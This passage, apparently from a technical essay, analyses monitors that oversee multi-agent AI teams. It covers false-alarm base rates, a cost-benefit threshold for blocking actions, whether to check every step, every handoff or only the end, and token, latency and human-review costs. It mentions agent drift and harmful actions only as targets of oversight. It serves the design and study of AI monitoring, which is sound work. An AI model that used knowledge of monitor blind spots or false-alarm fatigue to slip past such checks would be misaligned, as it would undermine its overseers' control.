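If the agents improve while the monitor stays the same, a larger share of its alarms will be false. This also explains why auto mode's second stage is useful. If 100 of 100,000 actions were bad, the first stage alone would catch 93 of them but also block about 8,500 acceptable actions, so only one alarm in 92 would be right.

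Small error rates also add up over a long run. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false block in 500 acceptable checked calls is

1 − 0.996^500 ≈ 87%

The average run of this length would have two false blocks. But errors probably cluster, because a classifier that misjudges one command is likely to misjudge similar ones. Some runs would then have many false blocks, and more than 13% would have none.

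Benchmarks can hide the problem of false alarms because they contain so many failed runs. About half of AgentForesight's test runs had failed, and 97% of its alarms were on failed runs, compared with 66% for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. If only 5% of runs failed and the error rates stayed the same, those shares would fall to about 63% and 10%.

### When intervening is worth it

Let p be the chance that the team has drifted, B the benefit of correcting it, H the harm of interrupting a team that hasn't drifted, and C the cost of the check. Intervening brings an average benefit of pB and an average harm of (1 − p)H, so it is worthwhile if

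pB > (1 − p)H + C

Solving for p gives the lowest chance of drift that justifies it:

p > (H + C) / (B + H)

Once the check has run, C no longer affects the decision to act on an alarm. In the auto mode example, p is 83/483, so blocking is worthwhile if B is more than about 4.8 times H. This condition is easily met when a false block makes the agent try once more and a bad action could delete a colleague's work.

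The *MASIF* replays give rough values for B and H, in percentage points of task success. Each cell shows the result with the original step, then with the correction.

| Team and tasks | Successes kept | Failures rescued |
|---|---|---|
| MetaGPT, exam questions | 98.0% → 91.7% | 1.0% → 47.2% |
| MathChat, olympiad problems | 82.0% → 78.0% | 28.0% → 51.0% |
| MrlX, web research | 40.2% → 39.2% | 9.5% → 5.8% |

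For MetaGPT, B is 46.2 points and H is 6.3. Leaving aside the resources the check uses, correction would do more good than harm when the chance of failure was above 6.3 / (46.2 + 6.3), or 12%. For MathChat, the threshold is about 15%. For MrlX, correction rescued slightly fewer failures than replaying the run, so these figures don't support intervening however likely failure is, although the difference could be due to chance. All the corrections targeted steps that Gemini had labelled as errors, and correcting a sound step after a false alarm might do more harm.

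### Every step, every handoff or only the end

Before running a check, the developer doesn't know whether it will raise an alarm. The detector's error rates therefore have to enter the condition:

πsB > (1 − π)fH + C

To compare places to check, suppose that a team makes 50 tool calls and five handoffs per run. The following numbers are invented:

- The team drifts in 10% of runs, and half of these cases begin at a handoff.
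- The monitor catches 80% of the drift it could detect at each checkpoint and flags 1% of acceptable work.
- Stopping drift before it does damage saves 60 minutes. Finding it at the end saves only 15, because some of the damage is permanent.
- A false alarm costs five minutes and a check takes three seconds.

The table gives average minutes per run. It treats nearly all the individual steps and handoffs as acceptable.

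| Where the monitor checks | Benefit | Harm from false alarms | Cost of checks | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every step | 4.8 | 2.5 | 2.5 | −0.2 |
| Every handoff | 2.4 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 1.9 |
| Only the end | 1.2 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 1.1 |

Checking every step catches the most drift, but here the checks and false alarms take slightly more time than they save. With a false-positive rate of 0.4%, checking every step would save a net 1.3 minutes per run. If early correction saved 600 minutes instead of 60, the net saving would be 43 minutes for checking every step, 23.5 minutes for checking every handoff, and still about one minute for checking only at the end.

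A developer can often do better by checking every handoff but only the tool calls that could cause lasting harm. For the supplier team, the developer would check the email but not the searches of the order records. This would keep much of the benefit of checking every step, with far fewer chances of a false alarm.

### Tokens, delay, extra turns and human time

Measuring everything in minutes simplifies the arithmetic, but a real monitor can save one resource while using more of another. SupervisorAgent, for instance, cut its team's token use by 30% but made the average task take 37% longer.

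The cheaper model can be the slower one. In Zhang and colleagues' cost comparison, which used prices from May 2026, DeepSeek-V4-Flash cost $0.24 per 1,000 checks and took 10.6 seconds per check, while Claude Haiku 4.5 cost $1.83 and took 1.3 seconds. Running 500 checks in sequence would therefore cost 12 cents and take 88 minutes with DeepSeek, or cost 92 cents and take 11 minutes with Claude. The agents could keep working during each check, but then the monitor couldn't reliably block an action before it ran. AgentForesight took about one second per check with no charge per call, but that excludes the cost of the graphics processor it ran on.

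The cost of running the monitor also excludes the work it creates for other agents. For example, untrained steering at every handoff raised the average number of turns per question from 9.2 to 24.1.

Human time may be the largest burden and needs to be measured separately, because token counts do not include it. In Hossain and colleagues' experiment, the median time with the most effective approval screen was 33 seconds. At that rate, a person would need about 4.4 hours to review all 483 alarms in the auto mode example and would spend more than three and a half of those hours on acceptable actions.
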